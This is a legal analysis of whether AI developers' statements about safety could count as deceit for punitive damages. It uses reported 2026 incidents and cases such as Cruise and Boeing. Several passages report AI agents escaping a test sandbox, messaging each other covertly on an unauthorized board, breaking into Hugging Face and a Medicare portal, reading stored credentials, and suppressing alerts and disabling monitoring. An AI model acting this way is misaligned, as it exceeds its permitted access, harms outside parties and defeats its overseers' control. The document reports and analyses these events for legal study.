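Fifteen other states have demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama is investigating whether the company broke the state's law against deceptive trade practices, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

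### What OpenAI knew when it spoke

Most of what is publicly known about the early warnings comes from OpenAI's own August 26 account. The table lists the warnings alongside the company's public statements.

| Date in 2026 | What happened, or what OpenAI said | Why it matters for deceit |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | OpenAI assures the public of strict control and constant oversight, according to California | Without a date and a speaker, nobody can judge whether it was honest |
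| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents going online without permission | Some employees know that the isolation has failed |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to agents and let the test continue | More employees know |
| July 5–8 | OpenAI opens a security incident, makes repairs and resumes testing | Security leaders know of a problem, but perhaps not how far it goes |
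| July 9–13 | Agents attack outside companies, including Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI appears to know yet |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI detects the agents on its own systems and links them to Hugging Face | The company knows that its controls have failed badly |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role, and writes that its tests run in "a highly isolated environment" | It is speaking after it knew |
| July 28 | OpenAI writes that it has found no other activity of comparable severity or scale | This depends on what its investigators had found by then |
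| August 26 | OpenAI admits that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" | It discloses the warnings of May and June |

California's two phrases would have become false at different times. A speaker could sincerely claim strict control until learning that agents had escaped. But the people who ran the monitoring would have known from the start which tests it covered, regardless of any escape. If California is right that OpenAI never set up the monitoring in its framework, a claim of constant oversight could have been a lie long before May.

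Suppose an OpenAI employee published a sentence on June 15 about the company's "secure, isolated" test environments. The writer may not have known that agents had gone online, though one team already did. Under *Southland*, the team's knowledge would count only if someone with that knowledge approved the sentence or supplied information for it.

The same sentence would be more suspicious on July 10. By then, security leaders had dealt with an outage that agents had caused, blocked a route the agents had used and removed exposed credentials. OpenAI says these leaders did not know about the message board and that the company had not yet understood what the unauthorized internet access meant for containment. If so, the leaders may have honestly believed they had fixed the problem. But according to Axios, the on-call staff had traced the June 27 alert to the message board, so somebody in the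 company's security operation knew about it a week before.

Willison's and OpenAI's accounts of the repairs differ slightly, in a way that could help a plaintiff. Willison lists deleting the agents' messages among OpenAI's responses to the outage, while OpenAI calls the deletion a side effect of rebuilding the software. If OpenAI deleted the messages on purpose, someone there must have known they existed. Work orders from that week should show which account is right.

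After July 20, senior staff could no longer plausibly claim ignorance, so if one of them had repeated an unqualified assurance of strict control in August, it would have been hard to explain as a mistake. The public record contains no such statement, but two sentences from late July deserve attention.

On July 21 OpenAI wrote that its tests "run in a highly isolated environment", in an announcement that agents had left that environment and attacked another company. Few readers can have thought the isolation had worked, although the present-tense claim, quoted alone, looks like an assurance the company knew was false. The announcement's omission of the earlier sightings in May and June is more troubling. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", so a reader could have assumed that there had been no warning. If the people who wrote the announcement knew about those sightings, they may have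 told a half-truth. In their favor, they described the findings as preliminary, and OpenAI published the warnings in a report five weeks later. It had already promised that report by July 29, before Alabama sent its subpoena.

The July 28 update is a better candidate for deceit. OpenAI wrote that "based on our review to date" it had found no other activity as severe or as extensive as the attack on Hugging Face. But on July 19 agents had taken administrator-level control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, and at some point they read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials. Many people would call that comparable to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI might answer that the sentence was about other companies' systems, or that its investigators did not yet understand the internal breach. The update did disclose a "small number" of cases in which models had used other people's exposed credentials.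 Whoever approved the sentence probably received briefings that week, and those briefings would show whether they believed it.

OpenAI has since made promises that are much easier to check. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that OpenAI says staff will receive an alert within 30 minutes if monitoring detects a problem, and that work will pause automatically if nobody resolves it. If the first alerts take six hours, OpenAI may only have been too optimistic. But a manager who sees those delays in the logs and then tells customers that the 30-minute system is working is lying about a present fact.

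Warnings from employees could also fill gaps in the table. OpenAI ignored employees who warned that its security was inadequate, according to the headline of a *New York Times* article listed in the AI Incident Database, a catalog of failures involving AI. A plaintiff would need to know when the employees gave the warnings, to whom, and whether they were worried about agents escaping or thieves breaking in.

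Even if a plaintiff proved that OpenAI lied, they would have to connect the lie to an injury to get punitive damages. The agents harmed Hugging Face, the obvious victim, by breaking into its servers, and nothing suggests that it had lowered its defenses because it trusted OpenAI's assurances. Hugging Face is in roughly the same position as the bystanders in the Tesla case. Its stronger argument would be that OpenAI consciously disregarded the safety or rights of others by continuing to test after the warnings. It would have to show that someone senior knew of the danger, and an on-call engineer who let a test continue on June 27 is unlikely to have been a managing agent.

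Bonta has made both kinds of accusation. On the day he sued, he said OpenAI had "misled consumers and the public". Six days later, he wrote in his weekly newsletter that the company had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The evidence so far fits the second accusation better.

### A lawsuit built on candor

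Four days before California sued, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and three other organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in the same San Francisco court. Their approach was nearly the opposite of California's. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* argues that the companies "have been frank" about the dangers of AI and that, "unfortunately", they are not wrong.

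Much of the introduction quotes the defendants. It includes Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world and a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that there is about a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". It also cites Elon Musk on "civilization destruction" and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". In a November 10 filing it cites, Anthropic told potential investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

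The groups allege that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems and are building more powerful ones anyway. The groups want an injunction, not money, so this suit cannot lead to punitive damages either. Its allegations are also untested, but a private plaintiff seeking punitive damages could use the same quotations.

Those quotations would be poor evidence of deceit, because the groups' argument depends on the executives having meant what they said. Nobody could easily claim that Anthropic had hidden the possibility of disaster when its chief executive had publicly estimated the odds of one. The groups would also have trouble accusing the companies of lying about catastrophic risk after telling a court that the companies were right about it.

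The quotations are much more useful for proving conscious disregard. Defendants accused of ignoring a danger usually say they did not know about it, and plaintiffs may spend years looking for a memo that proves otherwise. Plaintiffs can avoid much of that search if an executive has described the danger in an interview. Here the best evidence of knowledge is on television and in filings with regulators, while in DaimlerChrysler's case it was a set of minutes that somebody had tried to destroy.

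However, knowing about a danger in general is not enough, because California's courts ask whether the defendant was aware of the "probable dangerous consequences" of its conduct. Amodei's 25 percent estimate covers the whole future of AI, including what other companies and governments do, and does not measure how dangerous a particular test was. Altman's fear of the end of the world would not show that he expected agents to attack Hugging Face. California's allegation that OpenAI has been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade is more relevant, because the attack on Hugging Face was one.

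A company that warns of a danger may also be trying to reduce it. OpenAI ran the July tests to learn what its models could do and what safeguards they would need before release. It left off some of the protections in its public products because it could not measure how well a model hacks if the model refused to. This is a reasonable way to measure a danger if the sandbox contains the model, but it also means the test's designers knew how much depended on the sandbox. A jury could see the test as evidence of care or of recklessness, and would probably want to know what the designers had heard about the escapes in May and June.

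Judges should be wary of treating a public warning as a confession, because executives might then stop giving them, much as Viscusi thinks carmakers stopped analyzing risks. A warning can fairly prove that a company knew of a danger, but whether the company disregarded that danger should depend on what it did next.

### Frank about the future, misleading about the present

A company can describe a future danger honestly and still lie about what it is doing to prevent it. Suppose the owner of a chemical plant tells the neighbors that a leak could kill thousands of them, and that his engineers therefore inspect every valve each day. If he knows that nobody has inspected the valves since spring, he is lying about the inspections, even though the warning is true. The warning makes the lie more convincing, because someone who talks openly about a danger seems likely to be careful.

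California similarly alleges that OpenAI repeatedly warned about AI-powered cyberattacks while assuring people that it had appropriate safeguards. OpenAI could not answer the allegation about safeguards by pointing to its warnings, because warning people that agents are dangerous does not tell them that its sandboxes don't reliably contain those agents. Massey's vague warning about safety violations failed for a similar reason.

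Using the warnings as a defense would carry another risk for OpenAI, which faces both suits. If OpenAI told California that everyone knew how dangerous and unpredictable its agents were, it would help Public Citizen argue that OpenAI knew too.

A warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In April 2026 OpenAI could have written in good faith that agents "might one day" escape from a sandbox. Someone who wrote the same words in June, knowing that the internal team had seen escapes in late May, would have misled readers. Only disclosing the escapes would correct that impression. OpenAI's August report largely does so for the people who read it, but a customer who saw only a reassuring line on a product page would still not know about the escapes.

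## What if the misleading statement was made to a regulator or an outside evaluator?

A customer who doubts a company's safety claims can usually only buy something else. A regulator can demand the company's files and may be able to keep its product off the market, so a company that deceives a regulator can endanger people who have never read its advertising. That is the main reason a court might consider deceiving a regulator worse than lying to a customer. But regulators employ experts and can issue subpoenas, which should make them harder to fool than customers.

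The U.S. Supreme Court has not ranked deceit by who was deceived. Under *State Farm*, the deceit must have caused the plaintiff's harm, whoever the company deceived. Cruise and Boeing both admitted misleading federal regulators, but only Boeing misled them before anyone was hurt.

### Cruise's incomplete crash report

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

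The next morning Cruise employees described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a report that had to describe what happened before, during and after the crash, but it again left out the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the report, even when it filed another report ten days after the crash. This account comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

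In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, set up a safety compliance program and report on it every year. In return, prosecutors deferred the case for three years. NHTSA had already fined the company $1.5 million that September, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). The California DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash, which probably cost it more than both fines.

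The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, had reached a less damning conclusion. It found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on October 3, but it did not think the evidence established an intention to mislead the officials. Employees had planned to rely on the video to show what happened. Giving NHTSA the video helps Cruise just as publishing a system card helps an AI developer. However, Cruise's crash report to NHTSA was specifically required to cover what happened after the crash, and anyone who read only that report would have thought the car had stopped.

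The pedestrian would have had trouble using Cruise's report to NHTSA to increase her punitive damages, because Cruise made the report after the car had injured her. Judge Bloom kept the alleged concealment of data out of the punitive claim in the Tesla case for the same reason. Someone dragged by another Cruise car a week later would have had a much better argument, because NHTSA might have acted sooner if it had known the truth. The danger was serious enough that Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars the following month.

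### Boeing's statements about the 737 MAX

A group within the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, decides how much training pilots need before flying a new version of an airliner. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could automatically push the plane's nose down. Boeing had told the group that MCAS would operate only at high speed. In November 2016, two of Boeing's technical pilots learned that it could also operate at low speed, such as just after takeoff, but they did not tell the group.

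One of them wrote to the other that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". If he didn't know about the change when he made his earlier statements, they were honest errors. The deceit would have begun when he learned the truth and let the FAA keep relying on them.

The FAA group left MCAS out of its training report, and airlines' manuals left it out too. MCAS then forced down two planes, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, after a sensor gave false readings. The crashes killed 346 people.

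In January 2021 Boeing admitted that the two pilots had deceived the FAA. The U.S. Department of Justice wrote in the agreement that Boeing had thereby interfered with the group's evaluation of MCAS. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, but less than a tenth of that was punishment. According to the trade magazine American Machinist, the total consisted of a $243.6 million criminal penalty, $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines and $500 million for the families of the dead.

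In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to create an adequate program for preventing fraud, a finding the U.S. Department of Justice later cited among its reasons for a new agreement. That July Boeing agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States, according to a court filing by the U.S. Department of Justice (2024), but the judge rejected the deal in December. Prosecutors replaced it in 2025 with a $1.1 billion non-prosecution agreement, according to California Insider, and the judge dismissed the case that November.

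The same judge, Reed O'Connor of the federal court in Fort Worth, had ruled in 2022 that the people killed were victims of Boeing's crime. He reasoned that if Boeing had told the truth, the FAA would have required more training, and the pilots would have been better prepared when MCAS activated. His ruling concerned the rights of crime victims, not punitive damages, but it shows how a plaintiff could trace an injury to a lie told only to a regulator.

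Proving who lied was harder. In March 2022 a jury acquitted the pilot who wrote the message, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him. According to the 2021 agreement, senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. In California, that could have defeated a claim for punitive damages unless one of the two pilots counted as a managing agent. Boeing later accepted liability to compensate the families of those killed in the second crash, and they agreed not to seek punitive damages, so no jury in those cases decided what punitive damages the deceit warranted.

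### When federal law blocks the claim

A plaintiff injured because a company deceived a federal agency may be unable to sue over the deceit itself. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001). Patients said that bone screws in their spines had injured them. They sued Buckman, a consultant that had helped the manufacturer get the screws cleared by telling the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they were for arm and leg bones. The patients argued that the FDA would not have cleared the screws if it had known they were meant for spines.

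Chief Justice William Rehnquist held that federal law barred the claim. The FDA has its own powers to punish fraud and must balance punishment against its other aims. If juries in 50 states could also punish companies for misleading the FDA, companies might send the agency far more documents than it wanted. Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Clarence Thomas, agreed with the result but thought that a plaintiff should be able to sue if the FDA itself had found fraud and acted on it. Under his approach, an admission like Boeing's would matter a great deal.

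*Buckman* can also block punitive damages in an otherwise sound case. New Jersey generally does not allow them for FDA-approved drugs unless the manufacturer knowingly withheld or misrepresented information it had to give the agency. A jury awarded $9 million in punitive damages under that exception in a case over the painkiller Vioxx. In *McDarby v. Merck* (2008), a state appeals court threw out the award because it required the plaintiffs to prove fraud on the FDA. The plaintiffs kept their compensation for John McDarby's heart attack.

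For AI developers, *Buckman* matters most where a federal agency already reviews the product, as the FDA does with medical devices that use AI. It concerns fraud on federal agencies, so it would not stop someone from suing over a lie to California's attorney general or a private evaluator.

### Lobbying and the Noerr-Pennington doctrine

The other limit is the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which is based on the freedom to petition the government and named after two U.S. Supreme Court cases of the 1960s. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads paid for a publicity campaign to persuade officials to restrict trucks, and disguised it as the views of independent groups. The Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the campaign, even though it was deceptive. Later courts have also used the doctrine to protect lobbying from other kinds of lawsuits.

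The protection is weaker outside politics. In a 1972 case about trucking companies, Justice William Douglas wrote that misrepresentations "condoned in the political arena" lose their immunity in proceedings where an official or court decides a particular matter. If an AI company's lobbyist told state senators that no new law is necessary because developers can already contain their agents, the doctrine would probably protect the company from liability. The company would have a much weaker case if it made the same claim in a legally required report, because it would be supplying information that an official needed, not arguing about policy.

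### What a jury may still hear

Neither limit necessarily keeps the statement from the jury. *Buckman* bars claims that depend on fraud against the agency, but a plaintiff who sues over a defective product may need the same documents to show what the company knew. If the developer of a medical chatbot told the FDA that it had seen no dangerous advice, but its files contained 40 examples, the plaintiff could offer the files to prove that the developer ignored a known danger. Judges have disagreed about how far plaintiffs can also argue to jurors that the company misled the agency. They are more likely to exclude evidence of this if its main purpose is to suggest that the agency would have decided differently.

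*Pennington* (1965) allows something similar for lobbying. The Court noted that a trial judge could admit evidence of protected lobbying to show the "purpose and character" of other conduct, provided it was not unduly prejudicial. So if a senior executive privately admitted, while preparing testimony, that the company could not contain its agents, her admission might help prove that she lied to customers the same week, but the jury could not punish the company for the testimony.

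California law also generally bars private lawsuits over what people say in official investigations, although lawyers can still use those statements as evidence. A false answer to a regulator may therefore be more useful for proving what the developer knew than as the basis for a lawsuit.

### The new laws on false statements about AI

In *Derry*, the court asked whether the speaker honestly believed the statement. Newer laws on AI are stricter.

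| Law | What it forbids | State of mind | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, or, for large developers, compliance with their frameworks | No intent necessary, but a statement is exempt if it was both in good faith and reasonable | $1 million per violation, for large developers | January 1, 2026 |
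| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same | Much the same | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Giving the European Commission "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" when it asks | Intentional or negligent | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2026, for these fines |

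The California wording comes from *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Its good-faith exception applies only if the statement was also "reasonable under the circumstances". An executive who sincerely but carelessly announced that her company had followed its framework would have a defense to deceit but not to a violation of SB 53, so a penalty under that law would not prove that anyone had lied.

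New York's act originally covered only false or materially misleading statements that developers made "knowingly." In 2026 the legislature rewrote it to follow California's text closely. The change makes a violation easier to prove but weaker evidence of deceit, since a finding under the original wording would have come close to a finding of deceit.

The EU law goes further by forbidding "incomplete" answers. Cruise's report would clearly have broken such a rule, whatever its employees intended. A developer that openly refused a request for information could also face a fine. The law sets a separate, lower penalty of up to 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million for misleading national authorities.

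SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, which California (2025) defined as foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A false statement that a chatbot is safe for a lonely teenager would usually not be covered. Only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties, and an injured person can at most use a violation as evidence.

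SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, so they can't avoid the subject entirely. But the law may discourage them from discussing it in interviews and blog posts. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argued that companies would now avoid talking about catastrophic risk because any statement could get them into trouble.

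### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over the law began within six weeks of it taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity under the company's safety framework. OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, was more cautious, stating that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that level but was treating it as if it had.

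The Midas Project, the watchdog that had tracked the Seoul commitments, said the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's response that the framework was ambiguous and required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could do so, and said it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53.

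OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for that ability and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgment. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already ranked first in the world on measures of completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the framework and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The accusation remains untested, and the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

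OpenAI may have broken two rules. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and the good-faith exception does not apply to that duty. If the framework required the safeguards, an honest misreading would not excuse leaving them out. But the exception could protect the company's statement that it had complied, if its reading of the framework was reasonable.

For deceit, *Supervalu* focuses on what OpenAI's own staff thought the framework meant when they released the model. The best evidence would be earlier drafts of the framework or messages from OpenAI's safety advisory group. If the group had always understood the safeguards to depend on both conditions, OpenAI at worst drafted the framework poorly. The claim of compliance would look much worse if the group's members had expected to need the safeguards and someone proposed the narrower reading a week before the launch. OpenAI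 also had a lawful alternative, since SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Did SB 53 reach the July attack?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company apparently had no duty under SB 53 to tell California. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, but that such an incident must injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED he still thought it was strong but his work was not finished.

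KQED may have made the law sound narrower than it is. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists another kind of reportable incident, which requires no injury. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law excludes such deception only when it occurs in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, so the exclusion might not apply unless it also meant to test whether the agents would deceive OpenAI.

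The state would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI. Exploiting a software flaw to get online is an intrusion but not obviously a deception, and the agents' secret messages to one another are only slightly closer to one. A later case might fit better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI could still deny that this had raised the risk of a catastrophe.

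The ban on false statements has no exclusion for tests. Even if OpenAI did not have to report the attack, it could not lie about how it managed catastrophic risks from its agents. California does not cite SB 53 on the first page of its complaint, but the state can use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce duties from other statutes, because that law covers unlawful practices as well as deceptive ones.

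### OpenAI's answers to California

On September 29, 2026, Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued seven weeks later and alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says it received little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. OpenAI told Boone that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would keep doing so. No court has ruled on whether its answers were adequate.

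If California's description is right, this looks like secrecy rather than deceit. A regulator that is refused documents knows it lacks them, as Bonta did. OpenAI may also have had legitimate reasons for some redactions, such as protecting another company's security. And OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, which would be odd if it were trying to convince the state that little had happened.

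OpenAI's answer would become deceit if the company had presented the documents as complete or given a number it knew was too low. Lawyers should compare the count of 80 with the company's internal list on the day it answered. If the list had 140 entries and whoever approved the answer had read the list, OpenAI would need a good explanation, perhaps that it had counted several entries as one incident.

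### Telling Australia late

In Australia, the complaint is about delay. On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents the government released in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an inbox for security tips from the public.

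*'Expressed my disappointment'* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized OpenAI for waiting nearly three months to report a breach. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for at least part of that time. The delay most clearly attributable to the company is the 29 days between August 12 and September 10. It may have begun some days earlier, since the documents do not show when OpenAI's staff first noticed the breach. The government was also slow. Services Australia took about a day and a half to see OpenAI's email, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

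OpenAI's four weeks of silence about a break-in is hard to defend, but silence alone is a pure omission unless the company had a duty to speak. A lie requires a statement, such as an assurance in late August that OpenAI had contacted everyone its agents had harmed. If the person giving that assurance knew about the Medicare breach, it would be false and possibly deceitful.

The email deserves some suspicion because its wording plays down the breach, though it doesn't hide it. OpenAI wrote about a "security vulnerability" and said that its model had "identified a way" to make the server follow instructions, which a busy reader could take for a helpful tip from a researcher. But OpenAI also disclosed that the model had read internal files and created a test file on the server, and it offered to brief the agency and provide evidence. An Australian inquiry will examine whether OpenAI could face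 criminal charges, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026).

### The researchers who talked to METR

Outside evaluators cannot issue subpoenas, so they depend on what a developer chooses to show them. They also publish their conclusions. Under the Restatement, a person who lies to someone can be liable to a third party if he has reason to expect that the substance of the lie will reach that party and influence them. A developer that lied to METR about a model's safeguards would usually expect customers to read METR's conclusions. SB 53's ban does not specify an audience, so it could also apply to a private briefing.

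By early October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) described reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

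*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak said he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe Korbak as METR's technical point of contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They also deny being the source of a leak to the press. OpenAI disputes their version and says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but has not publicly explained what the three did wrong.

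Neither account shows that OpenAI lied to METR. The company may have had a good reason to fire the employee, such as his sending METR customers' data or security credentials without permission. Or it may have punished him for telling METR something embarrassing and true. That would be an attempt at secrecy, but an ineffective one, since METR had already published its report on the attack in late August.

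The documents Korbak sent METR could settle much of this. If OpenAI's managers had told METR that they had shared every relevant record while ordering Korbak to hold some back, they would have deceived METR, and his messages would help prove it. If OpenAI had told METR that some records were off limits and Korbak had sent them anyway, he would have broken a rule, but the company would not have deceived anyone.

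Korbak may have had little legal protection if he went beyond his instructions. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the law protects employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues. That list does not include outside evaluators. An employee who thinks a developer is misleading an evaluator such as METR is therefore safer reporting it to Attorney General Bonta than to the evaluator.

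### The examples Anthropic withheld

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) illustrates what the public may miss when a developer is more open with its evaluator than with the public. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' or users' intentions. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

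This could be ordinary redaction, since examples of what a monitoring system missed might teach people, or future models, how to evade it. Anthropic also did not hide the examples from METR, which was free to publish the conclusion it drew from them. By contrast, NHTSA could not have learned about the dragging from the report Cruise filed.

Still, people who read only the public version had a more favorable picture of the monitoring than METR did. The public version would be a half-truth if Anthropic had described the monitoring as strong while removing the evidence that it was not. Much would depend on whether the public version told readers that examples were missing, and roughly what kind. California's SB 53 lets developers redact the documents it requires if the redactions are needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe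 and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

An investigator could compare the public version with the unredacted one. If Anthropic removed monitoring successes as well as failures because both revealed how the system worked, the redactions were probably honest, but its explanation would be harder to believe if it withheld only the failures. Proving deceit would also require evidence that whoever approved the public version knew it gave the wrong impression. METR's review does not establish that, and no court has considered the question.

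## How much can proof of deceit add to an award?

Proof that a developer lied about safety can raise the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages that judges will accept. No formula sets the increase, and the plaintiff still has to persuade a judge that the lie justifies a larger award. Deceit tends to matter less when compensatory damages are already large, and it may not matter at all if the lie did not contribute to the plaintiff's injury.

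### Single digits and the pull toward 1:1

In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to set a maximum ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, but Justice Kennedy wrote that few awards with ratios significantly above single digits would be constitutional. He cited an earlier case in which the justices had thought that punitive damages of more than four times the compensation might be close to the limit, as well as 700 years of statutes that doubled, tripled or quadrupled damages. He called these ratios instructive but not binding. *New Limit on Punitive Damages?* (2004), a Federalist Society survey of the first state decisions to apply the ruling, found that some courts nevertheless seemed ready to approve any ratio below double digits.

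The limit also depends on the size of the compensation. A higher ratio may be acceptable if an especially bad act caused only a small economic loss, partly because four times a $500 loss would not pay for a lawyer. If the compensation is substantial, Kennedy thought the limit might be as low as 1:1, partly because compensation for distress can already include some punishment. Much of the Campbells' distress was outrage at how their insurer had treated them, and punitive damages exist partly to condemn such treatment. Someone deceived by an AI developer could face the same objection if the jury had already compensated them for the humiliation of being lied to.

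Although courts tend toward a 1:1 ratio, some have allowed higher ones. According to the Federalist Society's survey, Arkansas's highest court had no constitutional concern about a 4.2:1 ratio in a wrongful death case with millions of dollars in compensation. In *Romo v. Ford*, a case over a rollover accident, a California appeals court cut punitive damages from $290 million to $23.7 million, still almost five times the compensation.

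Courts may also allow a higher ratio if the injury is hard to detect. If only one victim in ten discovers the harm, a company that compensates just that victim has paid for a tenth of the damage it did, so making it pay for all of the damage would require punitive damages of nine times the compensation. The Utah judges in *State Farm* took this reasoning much further, relying on testimony that the insurer would be punished in at most one case in 50,000 because it acted in secret. Kennedy replied that this had little to do with the harm the Campbells had suffered. Courts can still allow a higher ratio for hidden injuries, but a plaintiff probably can't use the odds of detection to calculate the award.

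A plaintiff could still invoke the exception if deceit hid the injury itself. For example, a user whose chatbot secretly favored an advertiser's medicine might never learn why the treatment failed. But the exception should not apply just because a company tried to hide something. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own servers within days, so whatever OpenAI said about its sandboxes did not hide that injury.

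### Why Exxon paid no more than 1:1

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef off Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Its captain, Joseph Hazelwood, had gone to his cabin two minutes before a difficult turn. He had been treated for alcoholism, and witnesses said he drank at least five double vodkas before sailing. Jurors also heard disputed testimony that Exxon's managers knew he had relapsed. They awarded $5 billion in punitive damages, which an appeals court halved. In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court limited the punitive damages to $507.5 million, the same amount as the compensation.

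Souter described two kinds of conduct as more blameworthy than recklessness: taking a risk to increase profit, and willful or malicious action "taken with a purpose to injure". He did not say how to classify a lie. A lie told to sell subscriptions would usually be the first kind, but it would be the second only if the liar meant to hurt someone.

In *Exxon*, Justice Souter took the 1:1 limit from studies of past verdicts. In one large sample, the median ratio was 0.62:1 for juries and 0.66:1 for judges. These medians covered conduct from gross negligence to malice. Exxon had been reckless, but it had not acted maliciously or mainly for profit, the losses were large, and nobody could have overlooked the spill. Souter therefore thought the case belonged near or below the median, and he set the limit somewhat above it. By the same reasoning, a deliberate and profitable lie belongs in the upper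 half of the range, though Souter did not specify how high.

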